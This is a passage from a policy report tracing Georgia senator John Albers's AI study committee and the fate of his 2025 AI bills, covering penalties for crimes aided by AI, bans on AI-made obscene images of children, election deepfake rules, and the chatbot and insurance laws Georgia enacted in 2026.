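None of the recommendations deals specifically with the safety of the most advanced AI systems. The committee did not propose that developers test powerful models for dangerous abilities, report serious incidents or show that they can keep them under control. The liability proposal comes closest because it would cover those developers too, but it would apply only after someone had been harmed.

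The senators knew about the issue, because Stockburger had discussed superintelligence with them at length in 2023. They also had a California bill to look at, which set safety requirements for the largest AI models. The state's legislature passed it in August 2024, halfway through the committee's work, and the governor vetoed it in September. The committee organised its meetings by industry, which probably made the omission more likely, because a risk from the technology as a whole did not fall under any one industry. At the final meeting Albers mentioned *2001: A Space Odyssey* and *Terminator*, said that there was "truly a healthy fear" and called for guardrails. The guardrails in the report mostly cover deepfakes, personal data and government offices.

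The committee recommended continuing its work into 2025, which would have let it return to the subject. In March 2025 Albers introduced a resolution for a new study committee, and the Senate adopted it on 2 April, according to Plural's *SR 391* (2025). The final text, Georgia Senate's *Creating the Senate Study Committee on Artificial Intelligence and Digital Currency*, also covered digital currency and reserved no seats for outside experts. Jones never appointed anyone to the committee. This was probably not a judgement on Albers, since 12 of the 19 study committees in Georgia Senate's *2025 Special and Study Committees* (2025) had no members. One that did get members, co-chaired by Still, studied the effects of social media and AI on children.

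### Albers's own views

Albers's predictions about AI go well beyond anything the committee adopted. He gave them most fully in a 2024 radio interview, WUGA's *Georgia Senator John Albers sees opportunities and risks in AI*. He expected AI to help cure cancer and other diseases, raise farm output, and probably let people live "10, 20, 30-plus years longer than they do today". He also expected criminals and others to misuse it, and worried about personal privacy. On balance, he thought AI would do "more good than bad".

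Albers's most striking prediction was that AI would eliminate many more white-collar jobs than earlier innovations had, causing a shift in the workforce "like we have never seen before". He said that most innovations since the Industrial Revolution had affected blue-collar workers, which slightly oversimplifies the history, because computers had already replaced many typists and clerks. He also expected new jobs, such as caring for people who live longer, and advised workers to gain broad experience and stay flexible. That is sensible advice for one person, but it would do little to address a disruption as large as the one he described. The committee proposed retraining. It did not forecast white-collar losses, and one of its witnesses, Nicholas Creel of Georgia College & State University, had testified that AI would not replace people in the vast majority of cases.

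Albers consistently described regulation as a balance between guardrails and innovation, and the technology industry seems to have been comfortable with that. In October 2024 the Technology Association of Georgia, the state's largest technology trade group, named him its legislator of the year. He promised to keep the state's regulation "competitive and conducive to growth" in the Georgia Senate's announcement, *Sen. John Albers Named 2024 TAG Legislator of the Year* (2024). The association gave the same award to Representative Brad Thomas, who led the House's work on AI. Albers received the award six weeks before the study committee finished, so it was not a judgment on the committee's report or its liability proposal.

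By 2025 Albers was presenting AI policy partly as economic competition. In March he told Capitol Beat (2025) that Georgia had to be first in AI to remain the top state for business. In June, as Capitol Beat reported, he was one of six Georgia legislators, three from each party, who signed a letter against a plan in Congress to freeze state and local regulation of AI for ten years. He had complained in 2024 that state lawmaking can produce "50 versions of something", which is bad for consumers and businesses, but the freeze would have blocked the states' rules without setting a national standard. The US Senate voted 99 to 1 in July to remove the freeze from the bill, which left Georgia free to act on the committee's recommendations.

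## His artificial intelligence bills and what became of them

Albers introduced two AI bills in January 2025, within two months of the study committee's final report. Senate Bill 9, the "Ensuring Accountability for Illegal AI Activities Act," dealt with crimes committed using AI. Senate Bill 37, the "AI Accountability Act," dealt with government use of AI. Neither became law. Georgia enacted two AI laws in 2026, one on chatbots and one on health insurance, but they came from other bills.

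### The ban on AI-made images of children

The introduced text of the Georgia General Assembly's *Senate Bill 9* (2025) lists Albers first among the sponsors, followed by Shawn Still, Jason Esteves and Sheikh Rahman. Four of the six senators on the study committee sponsored it, two from each party.

The bill created a crime called "distribution of computer generated obscene material depicting a child". A person would commit it by knowingly distributing or soliciting such an image, or by possessing one with intent to distribute it. The image had to be obscene, made with an AI system, and realistic enough to convince an average observer that it showed a child under 16 in sexually explicit conduct, but the child did not have to exist. The penalty was one to 15 years in prison. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution reported that the bill would punish anyone found in possession of these images, but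 the text did not cover possession without intent to distribute.

In January 2025, police arrested a vendor who serviced a high school in Ellijay, on suspicion of using AI to turn photographs of female students into pornography. SB 9 had not passed either chamber, so existing Georgia law evidently allowed an arrest when the victims were real. SB 9 would have settled whether state law also covered images of people who only appeared to be children, which was unclear, according to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution.

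Kate Ruane of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a policy nonprofit, told the newspaper that the First Amendment limits which of these uses of AI a state can outlaw. In 2002 the US Supreme Court struck down a federal ban on computer-generated images of children, partly because it covered material that was not obscene. SB 9 largely avoided that problem by covering only obscene images. Its definition closely follows the Court's test, under which material is obscene if it appeals to a prurient interest, is patently offensive and lacks serious value.

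SB 9 would have repealed Georgia's existing offence of distributing obscene material and replaced it with the new crime. Read literally, it would have toughened the law on AI images of children but removed the general ban on distributing other obscene material. The Senate passed the bill with the repeal still in it. When legislators revived the ban on AI images of children in other bills in 2026, they left the existing offence alone, so the repeal was probably a drafting mistake.

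### The added sentence for using AI

The second part of SB 9 was much broader. Albers (2025) told constituents in *Weeks Two and Three Under the Gold Dome* that the bill would ensure more severe punishment for criminals aided by AI. This part applied to a long list of crimes, including stalking, theft, fraud, exploitation of elderly or disabled people, and offences against public order, but not murder, assault or robbery. The list also included "fraudulent election interference", although the 2024 House bill to create that crime had died in the Senate.

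Suppose someone uses a chatbot to write an advertisement for concert tickets that do not exist, and takes $200 from a buyer. In Georgia this is misdemeanour theft, and a judge could choose a fine or probation instead of jail. SB 9 would keep that option for a seller who wrote the advertisement by hand. If the seller used AI, the prosecutor could notify the defendant in writing, no later than the arraignment, that the state would seek an added sentence. If the jury then found beyond a reasonable doubt that the defendant had knowingly and intentionally used AI in the theft, the judge would have to impose six to 12 months' confinement and a fine of up to $5,000.

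For a felony, the minimum became two years in prison and a $5,000 fine. If the crime already carried a minimum of two years or more, the minimum rose by one year. The new child-image crime was on the list, so someone who made an image with AI and distributed it would probably face at least two years, and someone who only distributed it would probably face at least one.

The bill used almost the same broad definition of AI that the study committee had proposed. It defined "using" an AI system as being the proximate, or legally direct, cause of the system's receiving an input or providing an output. The AI did not have to make the crime easier or more harmful, so the bill might have covered a thief who used it only to correct the spelling in a message.

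Under Albers's original text of SB 9, the jury would have heard evidence about the use of AI in a separate stage after a guilty verdict. The Senate Judiciary Committee removed that stage in the Georgia General Assembly's *Substitute to SB 9* (2025). Removing it would have made trials shorter but let jurors hear the evidence before they decided on guilt. The committee also added the extra year for felonies with longer minimum sentences, for which the original rule would have added only a fine.

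The Senate passed this version, Georgia General Assembly's *Senate Bill 9* (2025), on 4 March 2025, two days before Crossover Day. The vote was 46 to 9, according to Capitol Beat's *Georgia Senate seeks enhanced penalties for using computers to generate obscenity* (2025). Albers argued that AI's power as a tool made longer sentences necessary. "It's about deterrence", he said. When senators discussed the difference between simulated and actual obscene acts, he replied that prosecutors would have discretion over the added sentence.

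Prosecutors would have had that discretion, because the rule would have applied only if they gave notice. But once they gave notice and the jury found that the defendant had used AI, the judge could not have gone below the minimum. The bill therefore relied almost entirely on prosecutors not to seek the added sentence for trivial uses of AI. The bill would have been better if it had limited the added sentence to cases where AI made the crime more harmful or harder to detect.

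### The House's election bill

On 11 March the House moved SB 9 from a criminal law committee to its technology committee, which replaced the text with a version on a different subject. Representative Brad Thomas, a Republican, carried the new version.

Thomas's earlier bill on political deepfakes, from 2024, passed the House by 148 to 22, according to Capitol Beat's *Georgia House targets deepfakes in political ads* (2024). Under that bill, any offence carried two to five years in prison. SB 9 made the first offence a misdemeanour and kept the same prison term for later ones.

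AGORA's *Georgia SB 9 (Ensuring Accountability for Illegal AI Activities Act)*, an entry in a database of AI laws and proposals, gives the full House text. The House text banned knowingly publishing "materially deceptive media" within 90 days of an election with intent to deceive voters, if the purpose was to influence the result significantly or to cause confusion about how the election was run. The term covered video, audio and still images that seemed authentic but showed a real person doing or saying something that never happened. The definition did not mention AI, so a fake made with ordinary editing software also counted.

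The ban applied only to people working for or similarly affiliated with parties, candidates and political committees. An unaffiliated voter or a foreign propagandist who posted a deepfake would not have broken it. This limit reduced the threat to ordinary political speech but left out many of the people most likely to make anonymous fakes.

Campaigns could still use AI-made imitations in advertisements if they labelled them. The label had to state who paid for the advertisement, who was being imitated, that the events might not have occurred and that AI was involved. In a video, the label had to fill at least 30% of the picture's height for at least 30% of the running time. The minimum fine for breaking these rules was $10,000.

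The House passed the substitute 152 to 12 on 27 March. Representative Charlice Byrd, a Republican, called it a violation of free speech. "Who decides what's deceptive?" she asked, according to Capitol Beat. Thomas answered that a labelled fake is not deceptive, and Todd Jones, the Republican who chaired the technology committee, said that voters needed accurate information. The substitute also exempted satire, parody, art and journalism.

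Byrd's question deserved a fuller answer. A jury would have decided whether a recording was deceptive, and the requirements of knowledge and intent would have protected people who made honest mistakes. But a prosecution could have begun only if the State Election Board recommended it, and the legislature and the two main parties choose that board's members. A label covering nearly a third of the screen would also have made some legitimate advertisements useless. In October 2024 a federal judge had blocked most of a California law on election deepfakes on free speech grounds, so a challenge in Georgia would have been likely.

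The need for the law was also uncertain. Scott Brennen of New York University said the feared flood of deepfakes had not appeared in the 2024 election (Tong, 2025, *Georgia House advances bill targeting deceptive AI in political campaigns*). There were isolated cases, including a New Hampshire robocall that imitated President Joe Biden's voice.

The House's election deepfake measure was consistent with a recommendation from Albers's committee, but the new text removed everything in his bill. Emanuel Jones, a Democratic co-sponsor, told Tong that nobody had talked to him about adding election deepfakes. Thomas described the election measure as a companion to the ban on child images, which the House had already passed in House Bill 171 (HB 171). Both would have become law if the Senate had passed them.

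### Why SB 9 is not law

The Senate left SB 9 unfinished when the 2025 session ended, and on 28 January 2026 it rejected the House's text. The House could then have dropped its changes or insisted on them, and insisting could have led to a conference committee to negotiate a compromise. The Georgia State Senate's *2026 Composite Status* (2026), the chamber's record of every bill, shows none of these steps by 27 March. A June copy of LegiScan's *Bill Texts* still lists the January vote as the last action.

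SB 9 died when the two-year legislative term's regular business ended in April 2026. Both chambers had passed a bill numbered SB 9, but they never agreed on one text and the governor never received it. Legilist's *SB 9* marks the bill "failed", while PolicyRisk's *Georgia SB 9* misleadingly marks it "Passed", perhaps because of the votes in both chambers.

### Three more attempts at the child-image ban

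HB 171 came closest to Albers's original bill. Thomas was its first sponsor, and the House passed it in February 2025 with 160 votes in favour. LegiPlex's *John Albers Authored & Sponsored Legislation* lists Albers as a joint sponsor, probably because he was to carry it in the Senate. By January 2026, FastDemocracy's *Crimes and offenses; obscenity; repeal and replace Code Section 16-12-80* listed Still as the senator carrying it.

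The Senate Rules Committee rewrote the bill in 2026. The Georgia General Assembly's *Substitute to HB 171* (2026) kept SB 9's title and its added sentences, raised the age limit to under 18 and covered creating images as well as distributing them. It reduced the penalty for some teenagers and exempted police work and legitimate medical, scientific and educational activities. But it replaced "obscene" with "harmful to minors", Georgia law's term for sexual material unsuitable for minors to see. Read literally, the new wording did not require the image to show a minor, so the crime could have covered private AI images of adults. That would have invited the free speech challenge that SB 9's wording had mostly avoided. LegiPlex's *Georgia 2025-2026 Regular Session All Bills* lists no step after a committee report on 27 March.

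The House tried again with Senate Bill 594, whose listed sponsors do not include Albers. The House Rules Committee's text (Georgia General Assembly, *Substitute to SB 594*) combined the child-image ban, the added sentences and the election rules, with a smaller and simpler label for campaign advertisements. It also added a crime of impersonating someone on social media, punishable by up to 20 years in prison. The House passed a substitute by 159 to 6 on 25 March, according to PolicyRisk's *Georgia SB 594*, which lists no later action.

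Senate Bill 398, by the Republican Bo Hatchett, instead targeted people who generate images without consent. The ACLU of Georgia (2026) first opposed the bill because it covered images that were not obscene and could have applied to satire. The group became neutral after legislators removed those sections. The bill did not pass, according to the Metro Atlanta Chamber's *2026 Sine Die Report* (2026).

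Both chambers voted by large majorities to ban AI-made obscene images of children, but never in the same bill. The ban probably failed because legislators kept attaching it to other proposals and ran out of time to agree on them. A bill limited to the ban would have had a better chance of passing.

### Bills on the government's own use of AI

Albers tried to carry out the study committee's longest recommendation with SB 37. The bill would have required government bodies to write and publish plans for their use of AI, and would have created a Georgia Board for Artificial Intelligence. Albers said the plans would show Georgians how their government uses and monitors the technology.

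The bill went to the Senate's economic development committee on 28 January 2025 and never left it. Albers had less control there than he would have had in Public Safety. The cost to small towns may also have hurt the bill's chances, though there is no public explanation for why it stalled.

House Bill 147 (HB 147) was more modest and got further. It would have required the Georgia Technology Authority to compile a yearly inventory of the AI systems state agencies use. *Georgia AI Laws and Regulation (2026)* (2026), from the legal information site Recording Law, adds that agencies would have reported what each system could do and whether it operated without human oversight. Local governments would have followed by the end of 2027.

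LegiPlex lists Albers as a joint sponsor of HB 147, but the bill began in the House and he was not its author. The House passed it on 20 February 2025. The Georgia House of Representatives' *2026 Composite Status* (2026) shows that a Senate committee approved a rewritten version, the bill returned to committee in January 2026, and the Senate had not voted on it by 19 March. The House's end-of-session list of bills does not include it.

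The technology authority has meanwhile imposed some similar rules without a new law. Chambers reports that executive-branch agencies must get the authority's approval before they buy or deploy AI tools. A 2025 standard also requires them to have qualified staff review official AI-generated content, audit their generative AI systems every year and report significant incidents within 48 hours. These rules are in some ways stricter than an inventory requirement, but they do not cover the cities, counties and school systems that the study committee also wanted to reach, and the authority can change them more easily than the legislature can change a law.

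### The two AI laws of 2026

Jason Anavitarte, the Senate's majority leader, wrote Senate Bill 540 (SB 540), on chatbots and minors. He had co-sponsored SB 9 and the resolution that created the study committee. Governor Brian Kemp signed SB 540 on 11 May 2026, and it takes effect on 1 July 2027.

The law bans chatbots from having sexually explicit exchanges or simulated romantic relationships with minors, according to the Georgia Senate Press Office's *Majority Leader Jason Anavitarte Applauds Signing of SB 540* (2026). Operators must provide parental controls, tell users they are talking to an AI system and direct users to crisis services if they express suicidal thoughts. Chambers adds that operators must use reasonable methods to verify age and may not offer rewards to increase engagement. The ACLU of Georgia had worried about adults' privacy but became neutral after legislators added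 protections for identifying data.

Senate Bill 444 prohibits health insurers from denying coverage based solely on an AI system's output. A qualified clinician must take part in the decision, and the system cannot override that person's judgment. Kemp's deadline to act on the bill was 12 May, after which an unsigned bill became law automatically, though Chambers still described it as awaiting his decision on 21 May. ungovr, a site that tracks AI rules, lists it as law from 1 January 2027. Neither account connects the bill with Albers.

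Both laws overlap with recommendations from Albers's study committee, which wanted people to be told whenever they deal with an AI interface and wanted humans involved in medical decisions. The committee may have made those ideas more familiar to senators. But the credit for SB 540 belongs mainly to Anavitarte, whose announcement cited testimony in the US Senate about children harmed by chatbots and did not mention the committee.

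### Federal override and the 2027 session

Albers opposed the federal freeze on state AI laws that Congress considered in 2025, but he also complained about differing state laws, so he might accept a national standard instead. Anavitarte took a similar position in May 2026, when he cited President Donald Trump's executive order calling for a national framework and argued that states still had a role in protecting children online. A revived SB 9 would fit that role better than the study committee's proposal to make AI companies liable for harm.

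Any bill from the last term must start again in 2027, and Albers will have fewer of his former colleagues to help. Of the six senators on the study committee, only he, Max Burns and Rahman will return. Still, who was listed as HB 171's Senate sponsor in 2026, and Ed Setzler lost their seats that November, and Esteves resigned in September 2025 to run for governor. Democrats take control of the House in January, so a Democrat will presumably lead the technology committee that replaced the text of SB 9.
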